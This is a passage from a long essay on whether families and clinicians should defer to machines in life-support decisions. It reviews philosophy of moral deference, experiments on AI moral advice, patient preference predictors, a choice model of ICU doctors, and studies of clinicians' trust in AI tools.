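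A survey is the closest thing to a test of how to weigh survival against burden. Prince and colleagues suggest that a hospital could ask its community about such trade-offs and use a model to compare a family's request with the answers. If 30 per cent of local people would want ventilation at a 40 per cent chance of survival, the doctor could hardly call the daughter's request unreasonable, which is useful to know before overruling a family. But the survey would not show that the other 70 per cent are right, or justify applying their judgement to a patient who did not share it.

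### Taking a moral judgement on another's word

Whether anyone should defer on the weighing itself is part of an older dispute about moral testimony, which usually concerns pure moral deference, meaning accepting a moral claim solely because someone else has made it. If the daughter accepts the doctor's word that her mother feels no pain, she is relying on medical knowledge in the ordinary way. But if she accepts the doctor's word that continuing would be wrong, without knowing why, many philosophers think there is a problem with her deference even if the doctor is right.

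Sarah McGrath examined the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains that she later presented it as a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. People readily defer to experts on other questions of that kind, so realists have to explain why morality should be different.

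Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should seek moral understanding, which a bare answer does not provide. For Hills, understanding is the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass". A daughter who stops her mother's treatment only because the doctor told her to lacks this understanding. She will not know whether the advice still holds if her mother's chances rise to 55 per cent the next day, and she will struggle to explain the decision to her brother.

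According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. In the Kantian version of this argument, someone who does the right thing merely because another person said so is not acting from duty. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses other possible explanations of why moral deference might be wrong, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that trusting moral testimony damages a person's character.

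Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She rejects Hills's account of understanding, arguing that its list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. On Sliwa's account, a nurse who has cared for many ventilated patients and judges well could have moral understanding even if she explains her judgments badly. Sliwa has also argued that moral testimony works the same way as other testimony.

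David Enoch's *Moral Deference* bases its defence of deference on a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If following an expert lowers that risk, deferring can be admirable and even morally required. Suppose the daughter would judge rightly in 70 per cent of cases like this and a wise friend in 90 per cent. If the daughter relies on herself because she wants to reach her own view, she triples the chance of wronging her mother, and her mother bears that added risk.

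The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills allows that people probably sometimes have most reason to defer. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to her, grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that relying on it is therefore bad or that people would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* treats deference as sub-optimal but suggests that the risk of acting impermissibly might almost always outweigh that flaw. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that the main objections to deference, which appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, all fail, but she defends a moderate pessimism on other grounds.

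Much of the remaining dispute is about how much a person's own understanding matters when someone else suffers the consequences of their errors. In a decision about life support, it is hard to see how that understanding could matter much if the adviser really is more reliable.

That proviso is the weak point in Enoch's argument. The daughter can't know that her friend is right 90 per cent of the time without knowing the right answers. She can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but she can check a moral adviser only against moral judgements, usually her own. If she and her friend agreed on 90 of 100 past cases, that wouldn't show who was mistaken in the other 10, which are the only cases in which deferring would have changed anything. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the general suspicion of moral deference in a related way, as suspicion of deferring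 to an epistemic peer, roughly someone no better placed to know than oneself. A peer's disagreement is a reason to reconsider one's view but hardly enough to justify adopting the peer's.

The daughter could review the 10 cases with her friend and realise that she had been wrong in eight of them. That would be good evidence of the friend's judgement, but she would have obtained it by following the friend's reasons and so gaining the understanding that Hills wants her to have.

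### From a human adviser to a machine

Enoch's argument applies to machines almost unchanged. It requires the adviser to be more likely to be right, but not to be conscious or kind. Hills's objection also applies, since an instruction to stop, given without reasons, teaches the daughter as little from a machine as from a doctor. However, a language model can also give reasons, and if she understands them and finds them good, she is no longer deferring.

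In some ways, a machine is easier to examine than a friend. Researchers can give it 10,000 invented cases, change one detail at a time and see whether its recommendations shift for a bad reason. But they can't judge its wisdom by the life it has led, as people often do with one another. If Sliwa is right about first-hand experience, a machine may lack part of moral understanding because it has never sat at a parent's bedside. The more hospitals use the same system, the more widely a badly chosen threshold would skew advice in the same direction, whereas human advisers err in different ways.

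Enoch's argument also depends on the weighing having a right answer. If several weighings are equally reasonable, there is no error rate for the machine to reduce. The daughter could still wrong her mother by imposing a weighing her mother would have rejected, but the remedy is better evidence of her mother's values rather than a machine with better values.

### Four positions on machine moral advice

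In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue that a human must always decide. They build on the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that clinical judgement has to settle what can be wrong, what can be done and what should be done for the patient. They accept that machines can help with the first two, but argue that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom from someone who has publicly committed to the patient's good and can bear responsibility for the choice. In their view, a machine cannot make that commitment or perceive suffering as a call for help, so if it made the decision, the patient would have no one to entrust herself to. They also say that a clinician who declines, without justification, to use a tool that reduces errors has failed professionally. But they want clinicians to keep their authority over the tool's outputs, and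 they would prohibit forced automation.

This is a good argument against letting a machine act alone, but a weaker one against deferring to it. A doctor who adopts a machine's recommendation can still answer for the decision, as she does when she follows a colleague's advice. The argument also focuses on the clinician and the machine, whereas the main disagreement about the ventilator is between two humans, and a rule that a human must decide does not settle which of them should.

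Someone persuaded by Enoch might prefer to defer wherever a machine's moral judgement has proved reliable. That reliability is best tested first on moral questions that people do not contest. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when the real reason for withholding it is cost. Most people would call that deceptive, so a system that searched records for it could build up a record of accuracy, and it might do better than a tired colleague who needs the bed. It is harder to justify extending that trust to contested questions. The imagined machine that was right on 98 per cent of plain cases was right on only 82 per cent of difficult ones. Nobody could have learned the lower figure from the plain cases, and nobody could measure an equivalent figure for contested moral questions.

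A more modest rule is to defer only on facts, and Prince and colleagues come close to endorsing it. They think the more accurate prognosis might carry the most weight in a hospital that relies on medical opinion to decide what is futile. But they deny that machine learning can determine an acceptable threshold, and they insist that doctors or courts keep final responsibility. This rule is the easiest of the four to defend because clinicians and patients would defer only where a track record can support doing so.

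The rule also doesn't resolve the disagreement between the daughter and the doctor, who accept the same estimate but differ over whether to continue treatment. Someone with authority would then have to decide. Prince and colleagues report that Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they judge futile after consulting an ethics committee, while in Canada the surrogate or an independent board makes the final decision. The rule also requires outputs that separate facts from values, but developers make a value judgement when they choose which outcome to predict.

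Finally, a machine could challenge people's reasoning and leave the conclusion to them. *What Should (A)I Do?*, a psychology dissertation (Wolff, 2026), reviews proposals of this kind, including "Socratic" systems that encourage reflection through dialogue and Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral adviser, which would help users apply their own moral standards more consistently. Nobody has to establish that such a machine is morally reliable. It might point out that the daughter said last week that her mother dreaded dependence, but is now arguing as if only survival mattered. The daughter can judge that objection on its merits, and if it is sound, it will help her understand her decision better.

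Several proposals for AI in clinical ethics consultation, the service that helps hospitals resolve such disputes, take this form. Prince and colleagues describe an online platform that would use the patient's history, prognosis and goals of care to produce a table showing where the parties agree, where they differ and which claims are factually wrong. In the ventilator case, the table might show that both sides accept the forecast and disagree only about how much disability the mother would have tolerated.

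Other models come from legal disputes. Divorcing couples use Family Winner to rank the items they are fighting over, and the program then proposes a division. ReConsider helps people rework their positions until they agree or accept that they cannot. Dividing property is a poor model for life support, although the daughter and doctor could agree to continue treatment for two weeks and then reassess. Critics also object that such programs treat values as numbers and leave out the emotions in a dispute. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with its own prognosis could add a third side to the dispute. Their review is largely theoretical, so the case for these tools does not yet rest on evidence that they resolve life-support disputes.

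### Experiments on machine moral advice

Using a machine only to challenge people assumes that they will judge its advice on the merits. Experiments on moral advice give some reason to doubt that they will.

Wolff ran four experiments comparing advice from AI with advice from humans. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly German students, read nine dilemmas. Wolff randomly assigned them to receive advice labelled as coming from an AI, advice labelled as coming from a human moral expert, or no advice. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, so the two advice groups differed only in the label. Each piece argued for either the utilitarian option, which aims at the best overall outcome, or the deontological one, which respects a rule or duty.

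Deontological advice multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75 when it was attributed to an AI and by 1.78 when it was attributed to a human. In Wolff's statistical model, a typical participant's probability of making that choice rose from about 42 per cent to 56 or 57 per cent. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect when attributed to either source.

These effects are moderate. Participants followed the AI's advice 54.8 per cent of the time and the human's 54.1 per cent. Wolff chose the direction of the advice at random, so someone who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. Two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis were practical choices with no moral conflict, such as whether to take a train or a bus.

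Wolff's other experiments changed the setting:

- In twenty everyday dilemmas, altruistic and egoistic advice both influenced decisions.
- When an AI and a human gave advice at the same time, participants mostly followed them if they agreed. If they disagreed, participants went by the content and by how helpful it seemed, not by who had given it.
- When participants decided first and then received opposing advice, they became substantially less likely to keep their original choice. This was especially true of utilitarian choices in dilemmas about sacrificing lives.

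None of the four found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 American military cadets to work for three months with either a humanoid robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets) in the same supporting role in simulated operations. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. Saving all the civilians would result in 6 million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would result in 4 million.

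After the adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human changed their answers. After the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original answers.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, and every cadet heard the recommendations in the same order, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from second thoughts or a wish to give the expected answer. It is also too small to show that robots and humans are equally persuasive, since the two rates (49 and 48 per cent) are compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. The reversals are still worrying, because many cadets moved towards each recommendation in turn even though the two were opposed and could not both have been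 right.

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues changed people's choices without giving any advice. Participants answered 14 questions and then received an assessment of their moral outlook that was actually random. They then chose between potential kidney recipients in 20 pairs. Participants whom a supposed AI had told that they would care more about life expectancy tended to favour patients with a higher life expectancy. The effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists, so the source mattered here, unlike in Wolff's experiments.

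The poster gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence. But its design is relevant to any consultation tool that summarises what a relative seems to value, because a false summary could change the daughter's decision even if the tool made no recommendation.

### How people can distrust advice and still be moved by it

People often say that they do not want moral advice from a machine. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes research led by Jim Everett at the University of Kent, in which participants preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when the advice was identical. Those who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with it in future. Some of the cadets felt the same way, and one who had worked with the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

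These findings are compatible with the experiments on advice, because the Kent researchers asked people what they thought of the advisers, while Wolff and Tossell and colleagues recorded what people chose. A person can reject an adviser and still accept the argument, for example that one option saves 2 million more lives. Cadets who moved towards the robot's recommendation often explained that it meant fewer deaths, and at most 8 per cent of responses at either stage included anything like "I was just following the adviser".

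Good arguments probably don't fully explain why machine advice influences people. Wolff thinks that people use advice to avoid the effort of a hard choice, and this can work whoever gives the advice. Wolff also reviews experiments by Krügel and colleagues in which ChatGPT's advice shifted people's moral choices whether or not it came with reasons. Telling participants that the advice came from a machine did little to reduce the effect, and they underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

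A daughter who says she ignored the hospital's recommendation may therefore be sincere but mistaken. The hospital could find out whether the recommendation influenced her only by recording her view before she saw it, as researchers do when they measure reliance.

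## Machines that predict what a patient or a medical team would choose

A hospital can ask a machine to predict which choice a particular person or group would make, rather than to judge which choice is right. Researchers can at least partly check such predictions, and nobody has to establish that the machine has good values of its own. Some systems predict what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and a newer one predicts what a team of intensive-care doctors would do.

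### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when a key decision was due. They also set out the accepted order of standards for a surrogate, the person who decides on the patient's behalf. The surrogate should first follow any wishes the patient expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want. Without such wishes, the surrogate should use substituted judgement, choosing what the patient would have chosen given her values and the way she lived. If nobody knows anything about her values, the surrogate should choose whatever serves her best interests. Most people never write a directive, so surrogates often have to rely on substituted judgement.

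Researchers test how well relatives predict a patient's choices by studying patients who can still speak. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, they describe a scenario, such as a coma after a major stroke, and ask the patient whether she would want a ventilator. They separately ask a relative to predict her answer. A review of 16 such studies covered 2,595 patient-relative pairs and 19,526 paired answers. The relatives were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Relatives whom the patient had picked to decide for her did no better than those the law assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference.

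Some individual studies of discussion had more encouraging results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study in which relatives predicted the patient's choices more accurately after listening to her talk about her values with a researcher.

Raw accuracy can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, relatives predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so assuming that every patient wanted it would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. A predictor therefore has to beat both the relatives and the simple rule of assuming that everyone wants what most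 people want.

Relatives can choose wrongly because of their own preferences as well as ignorance of the patient's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and that differences in attitudes to risk might explain some errors. For example, a daughter who would want ventilation if it offered any chance of survival may choose it for a mother who would refuse it.

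### From a survey to a model of one person

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population, recording characteristics such as age, religion and education and asking which treatments people would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then find which characteristics went with which choices. For a patient who could not speak, staff would enter her characteristics and receive a probability that she would want the treatment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) gives the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The predictor would use the answers of thousands of people like her to estimate whether she would want intensive care.

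The method is weakest for unusual people. If 70 per cent of the women who share a patient's recorded characteristics would refuse ventilation, the predictor gives each of them a 70 per cent chance of refusing, including those who would accept it.

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would work as follows:

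1. The patient agrees in advance to the use of her data and excludes anything she does not want used, such as old social media posts. If she never did so, her surrogate might give permission.
2. Developers collect text by or about her, such as medical records, questionnaires, emails and blog posts, and perhaps her purchasing history.
3. They fine-tune a large language model on this material. Such a model works by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and fine-tuning continues its training on a narrower set of texts, so that its predictions shift towards what this person would write. Developers can repeat the training more often on medical records than on purchases, to give the records more influence.
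4. Relatives or clinicians describe the decision and ask what she would want.
5. The system produces her likely choice of treatment, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences are.

Most of the risk is in the third step, because a model that has learned to write like a patient may still predict her choices poorly.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed a prototype. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a version in development that learns from structured scenarios. It is meant to capture how much a person cares about longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and how those priorities shift. This method requires more effort from people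 than collecting their old emails, but it produces evidence about the kind of choice the predictor will have to predict.

### Tests of the predictors

Starke and colleagues report the largest test of the idea in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each model on people left out of its training data. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

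The models beat the partners on the same people and the same question, which is better evidence than comparing 70.6 per cent with the 68 per cent from older studies of other scenarios. But this comparison covers only one question, and a person's view on CPR may be a poor guide to her view on months of ventilation. None of the models learned from a person's own writings, so the result supports the survey-based proposal more directly than the personalised one.

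There is less evidence for language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 samples of patients' treatment choices and had it predict further ones. It predicted 70.5 per cent of them correctly. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of how individual people would allocate a donor kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's later ones. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82 per cent of later decisions when people had to choose and 76 per cent when they could be undecided. The earlier decisions therefore contained enough information to predict most of a person's choices, but the language models made little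 use of it. Fine-tuning the language models might work better, but developers should test a simpler model alongside them.

Earp and colleagues are more encouraged by a study that gave language models interviews with individual people. The models predicted those people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, nearly matching how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that those models were given the whole interview when they made their predictions. She expects a model fine-tuned on years of scattered messages to be less accurate.

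Trials of a personalised predictor are likely to start small, since each patient needs a separate model. Suppose a trial enrols 12 patients and their relatives, and the predictor correctly predicts nine patients' answers to the main question while the relatives correctly predict eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the predictor's accuracy would run from about 43 to 95 per cent, so the predictor could be far better than the relatives or considerably worse. Asking each patient 50 questions would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy for those 12 people but would show little about its accuracy for others. A trial of this size can show whether patients will finish the training and whether the predictor fails badly, but not that the predictor should replace a relative.

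### Objections to predicting a patient's wishes

Critics of the survey-based predictor say that it uses the wrong kind of data. A woman's age and religion may correlate with refusing ventilation without being her reasons. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection, but its data may be inauthentic, because people often present an edited version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can use interviews or medical records instead, and that people also polish their answers when they discuss future care with a doctor. That is true, but it means that the alternatives share the flaw. Developers would have to compare predictors trained on different sources to find out which sources help.

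A deeper objection is that even a correct prediction fails to respect a patient if the machine cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that this objection holds machines to a stricter standard than relatives. If a daughter accurately reports that her mother would refuse ventilation, few people would object that the daughter cannot explain why.

Marchegiani describes a stronger version by the philosopher Annoni, for whom respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on Buchanan and Brock, similarly argue that someone who signs an advance directive makes a decision and doesn't just leave evidence of what she would prefer. They conclude that digital tools could do more good by helping people write directives. The difference between a decision and evidence is a good reason to follow a directive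 over any prediction, but not much of a reason to prefer a relative's guess, which is also an inference about someone who made no decision.

Preferences also change. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss the criticism that people often cannot anticipate what they will want until they are in the situation. If so, training and testing a predictor on people's forecasts of their own wishes is circular. It could predict almost perfectly what healthy people say about ventilators but poorly predict what they would want once on one. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a directive may be many years out of date. One proposed remedy, a "digital life model", would adjust a person's present values using evidence of how similar people's views changed when the event happened. That might improve accuracy, but it would again rely on the population data that personalisation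 was meant to avoid.

Marchegiani's own objection is that the predictor is unnecessary if the patient's messages and records contain relevant statements about her wishes, because relatives would do better to read those statements. If the messages and records contain none, the model relies on general patterns from its original training, and its output is unhelpful or even misleading, because it sounds like her.

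She illustrates this with Alice, a brain-damaged patient who will be completely paralysed if she survives. For most of her life Alice followed a church that condemned withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she repeated its view many times. Recently she told a friend in confidence that she had doubts, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she expressed more often, whereas a person who read her messages would notice when she wrote each one and to whom.

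Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead of a predictor. It would search a patient's messages for relevant statements, both for and against treatment, and show them word for word with their date, source and context. The surrogate and clinicians would then interpret them. Showing these statements would expose more of the patient's private life than a prediction does, so Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

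The dilemma is convincing when the evidence is a few clear statements, but less so when it is hundreds of weak clues, none of which mentions life support. A model might combine those clues better than a grieving relative could, though nobody has yet shown this. The second half of the dilemma also depends on what surrogates want from the tool. A prediction from general patterns does not meet Marchegiani's requirement that it rest on the patient's own values, but it may still be right more often than a relative is.

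Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalised predictor could also cite evidence. For instance, it might cite a 1990 email to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like that. But Marchegiani notes that there is not yet a reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular message. Relatives would need to see the actual email before giving the citation any weight, so even a good predictor would need something like Marchegiani's retriever.

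### A model of how intensive-care doctors choose

The other approach starts from the doctors' choices. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) studied doctors at two hospitals in Amsterdam, using a method that economists developed to infer what consumers value from what they choose. The method suits decisions that doctors find hard to explain, because nobody has to state a rule.

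A group of the doctors first agreed on 12 criteria, including age, frailty, expected disability and whether the patient or family would find that disability acceptable. The researchers then invited 75 intensive-care specialists and trainees, of whom 36 completed the experiment. For each of 25 hypothetical patients, they chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. Software had selected the combinations of criteria so that the researchers could learn as much as possible from the 900 choices about how much weight the participants gave each criterion.

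The resulting model adds up the weights for a patient to give a score for continuing, *S*, and another for a one-week trial, *T*. Withdrawal has a score of zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

*e*^*S* / (*e*^*S* + *e*^*T* + 1).

The table, calculated from the published weights, shows how far some of the criteria could lower the odds of continuing over withdrawing.

| Criterion | Change across the cases | Odds of continuing divided by |
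|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 to 85 years | about 260 |
| Patient or family values | Disability possibly acceptable to most likely unacceptable | 27 |
| Expected lung impairment | None to severe | 14 |
| Expected heart impairment | Mildest to most severe class | 13 |
| Frailty on admission | Lowest to highest level | 9 |
| Expected neurological impairment | Little or none to severe disability | 4 |

The figure for age is rough, because the model assumes that every 15-year step has the same effect, and the researchers found signs that this was not so. Still, across the range of ages studied, age affected the doctors' choices more than the patient's or family's view of the disability did. A hospital that adopted the model would also adopt that priority, which patients might not share. But people can inspect how much weight the model gives each factor, which is harder with a language model.

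Suppose the woman on the ventilator was fit before her injury and is not suffering much, and her heart, lungs and kidneys should recover. She is not improving, needs months more of intensive care, and would be left with severe neurological disability and a feeding tube. If she might accept that life, *S* is 5.42 and *T* is 2.57 (with her age set at 55, the nearest option), and the model predicts that 94 per cent of doctors would continue, 5 per cent would choose a trial and fewer than 1 per cent would withdraw. If she would most likely find the disability unacceptable, the figures become 75, 16 and 9 per cent.

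By this estimate, the doctor who wants to stop is in a small minority. But the model does not include her 40 per cent chance of survival, which the doctor and the daughter are weighing. The hypothetical cases also did not specify a disease, a limitation that Thoral and colleagues acknowledge.

The system displays its percentages as the share of colleagues who would make each choice, but they are the model's estimates, and no doctor may ever have considered that particular combination of criteria. The model also gives all the doctors the same weights, so it can't distinguish a team split between two firmly held views from one in which everybody is unsure. On the 900 choices used to build it, the model gave the option a doctor chose a typical probability of about 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess among three options. That is a respectable fit for this kind of model,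 but it leaves much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

### Whether agreement with colleagues is evidence of being right

On a factual question, agreement among colleagues can be good evidence. If three doctors each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a larger group will do better. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 35 per cent of the time, and adding more such doctors lowers that figure. Consensus is therefore useful evidence only if individual doctors tend to be right. Their errors are also seldom independent, because they train together and work under the same pressures.

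Researchers can measure how well doctors act on patients' wishes, though not how often doctors weigh a decision correctly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences for end-of-life care only 30.2 per cent of the time. Thoral and colleagues note that in similar choice experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support. A consensus of doctors might therefore keep some patients on ventilators longer than the patients would want.

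Agreement is better evidence of consistency. If a doctor proposes to withdraw treatment where most colleagues would continue, the difference may come from fatigue or a shortage of beds, so the reason is worth asking for. Many medical societies and laws also let the professional standard determine which treatments are futile, and a survey of doctors' choices can help identify that standard. However, 36 doctors in one city are a small sample of a profession. Even among them, trainees gave frailty significantly more weight than specialists did, so the apparent consensus would shift with the mix of trainees and specialists.

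Thoral and colleagues recognise that their system could reinforce majority opinion, and they show percentages instead of a recommendation partly to reduce that risk. This may not help much, since a doctor who reads that 9 per cent of colleagues would continue can easily take it as an instruction to stop.

### How much weight a surrogate can give each output

Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler described three possible roles for their predictor. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

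The accuracy figures do not support a strong default. Suppose a patient's daughter is right 68 per cent of the time and a predictor 70 per cent, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent. They will agree in 57 per cent of cases and be right in 83 per cent of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right 52 per cent of the time and the daughter 48 per cent. The prediction can give her good reason for confidence if it matches her view, but hardly any reason to defer if it doesn't. Agreement is weaker evidence if both have simply assumed that the patient wants what most people want.

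These are averages, and the daughter often knows more about her mother than an average can show. If her mother told her last month that she would never want to live on a ventilator, a predicted 70 per cent chance that she would want one should count for very little. The prediction may deserve more weight than the daughter's guess if the two of them had not spoken for ten years.

A weak default makes most sense for a patient who has no surrogate, provided that clinicians look for evidence against it. When there is a surrogate, even a weak default could determine many decisions, because people often leave defaults in place, as the palliative care trial by Parikh and colleagues suggests. For the daughter, the prediction is better used as a second opinion, ideally one that she reads after recording her own view. She can treat each statement that a retriever finds as one piece of evidence and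 ask when her mother said it, to whom and why.

The model of doctors' choices can serve as a second opinion on the doctor's judgement. If it predicts that 75 per cent of colleagues would continue, the daughter has grounds to ask why her mother's doctor would not, or to ask for another doctor's view. The prediction is not independent evidence of what her mother wants, because somebody has to enter the mother's values first. If the daughter supplied them and was mistaken, the prediction will be based on her mistake.

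Most patients seem willing to have a predictor involved. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9 per cent supported using a predictor if they became incapacitated and 15.2 per cent opposed it. Surrogates are supportive but more guarded. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care.

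A patient could settle much of this herself by stating in advance how much weight a prediction should have against her family's judgement. While she is still well, she could also have the predictor draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. Earp and colleagues attribute this suggestion to Ballantyne and Style. Her daughter could then follow her mother's own decision, and would need a prediction only for situations the directive did not cover.

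## How clinicians come to trust a system, and why they reject good advice

A survival estimate or a preference prediction can help a patient only if the people treating her consider it. Clinicians often reject advice that would have corrected them, as physicians in the CORA study did more than a third of the time. This resistance can begin before a clinician has used the system.

### Trust before the first case

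Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, measured how doctors respond to a tool they have never used. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. For each case, the physicians estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. Some physicians, chosen at random, were told that the result came from a urine dipstick test, which they use routinely. The others were told that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's records. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80 per cent and specificity of 60 per cent, so their results deserved equal weight.

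The dipstick result moved the physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI result moved them by about 11, or 41 per cent less. Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI almost completely. Of those given the AI result, 34.1 per cent changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7 per cent of those given the dipstick result. The physicians who used the AI responded to a positive result as strongly as dipstick users did.

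The physicians responded less well to negative results. At the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, so a negative result should change a doctor's estimate more. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows the probability of infection that an average physician who began at 50 per cent would settle on.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
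|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians given the dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians given the AI result | 65% | 35% |

Huang and colleagues think that training explains the contrast. Physicians are taught that this dipstick is better at ruling infection out than at confirming it. Nobody had taught them an equivalent rule for the AI, and giving them its sensitivity and specificity did not make up for that. After a negative result, physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

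The physicians who ignored the AI prescribed about as well as the others by several measures. They were also similar in age and familiarity with generative AI, but they were less likely to work in clinics that made heavy use of video consultations, email and microscopy. In written comments, physicians who used the tool tended to mention that it drew on more data than they had. Those who ignored it more often expressed general scepticism, and one sceptic described it as "not a real tool but a computer program".

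This experiment can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new, because the dipstick was both familiar and not AI. Doctors might have discounted an unfamiliar chemical test too.

### When stated trust and reliance part

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem by changing only the stated source of the advice. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis prepared by human experts. Some participants read that the diagnoses came from an AI, and the rest read that they came from an experienced radiologist.

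The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while the other doctors showed no clear difference. But the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI's advice did not measurably change how they used it.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. The participants also only had to give an opinion of the advice when they rated it, but they had to give an answer when they made a diagnosis. They already had a suggested answer in front of them while they looked at the X-ray, and a doctor can think poorly of a suggestion but be unable to think of a better one.

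The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more recent randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist.

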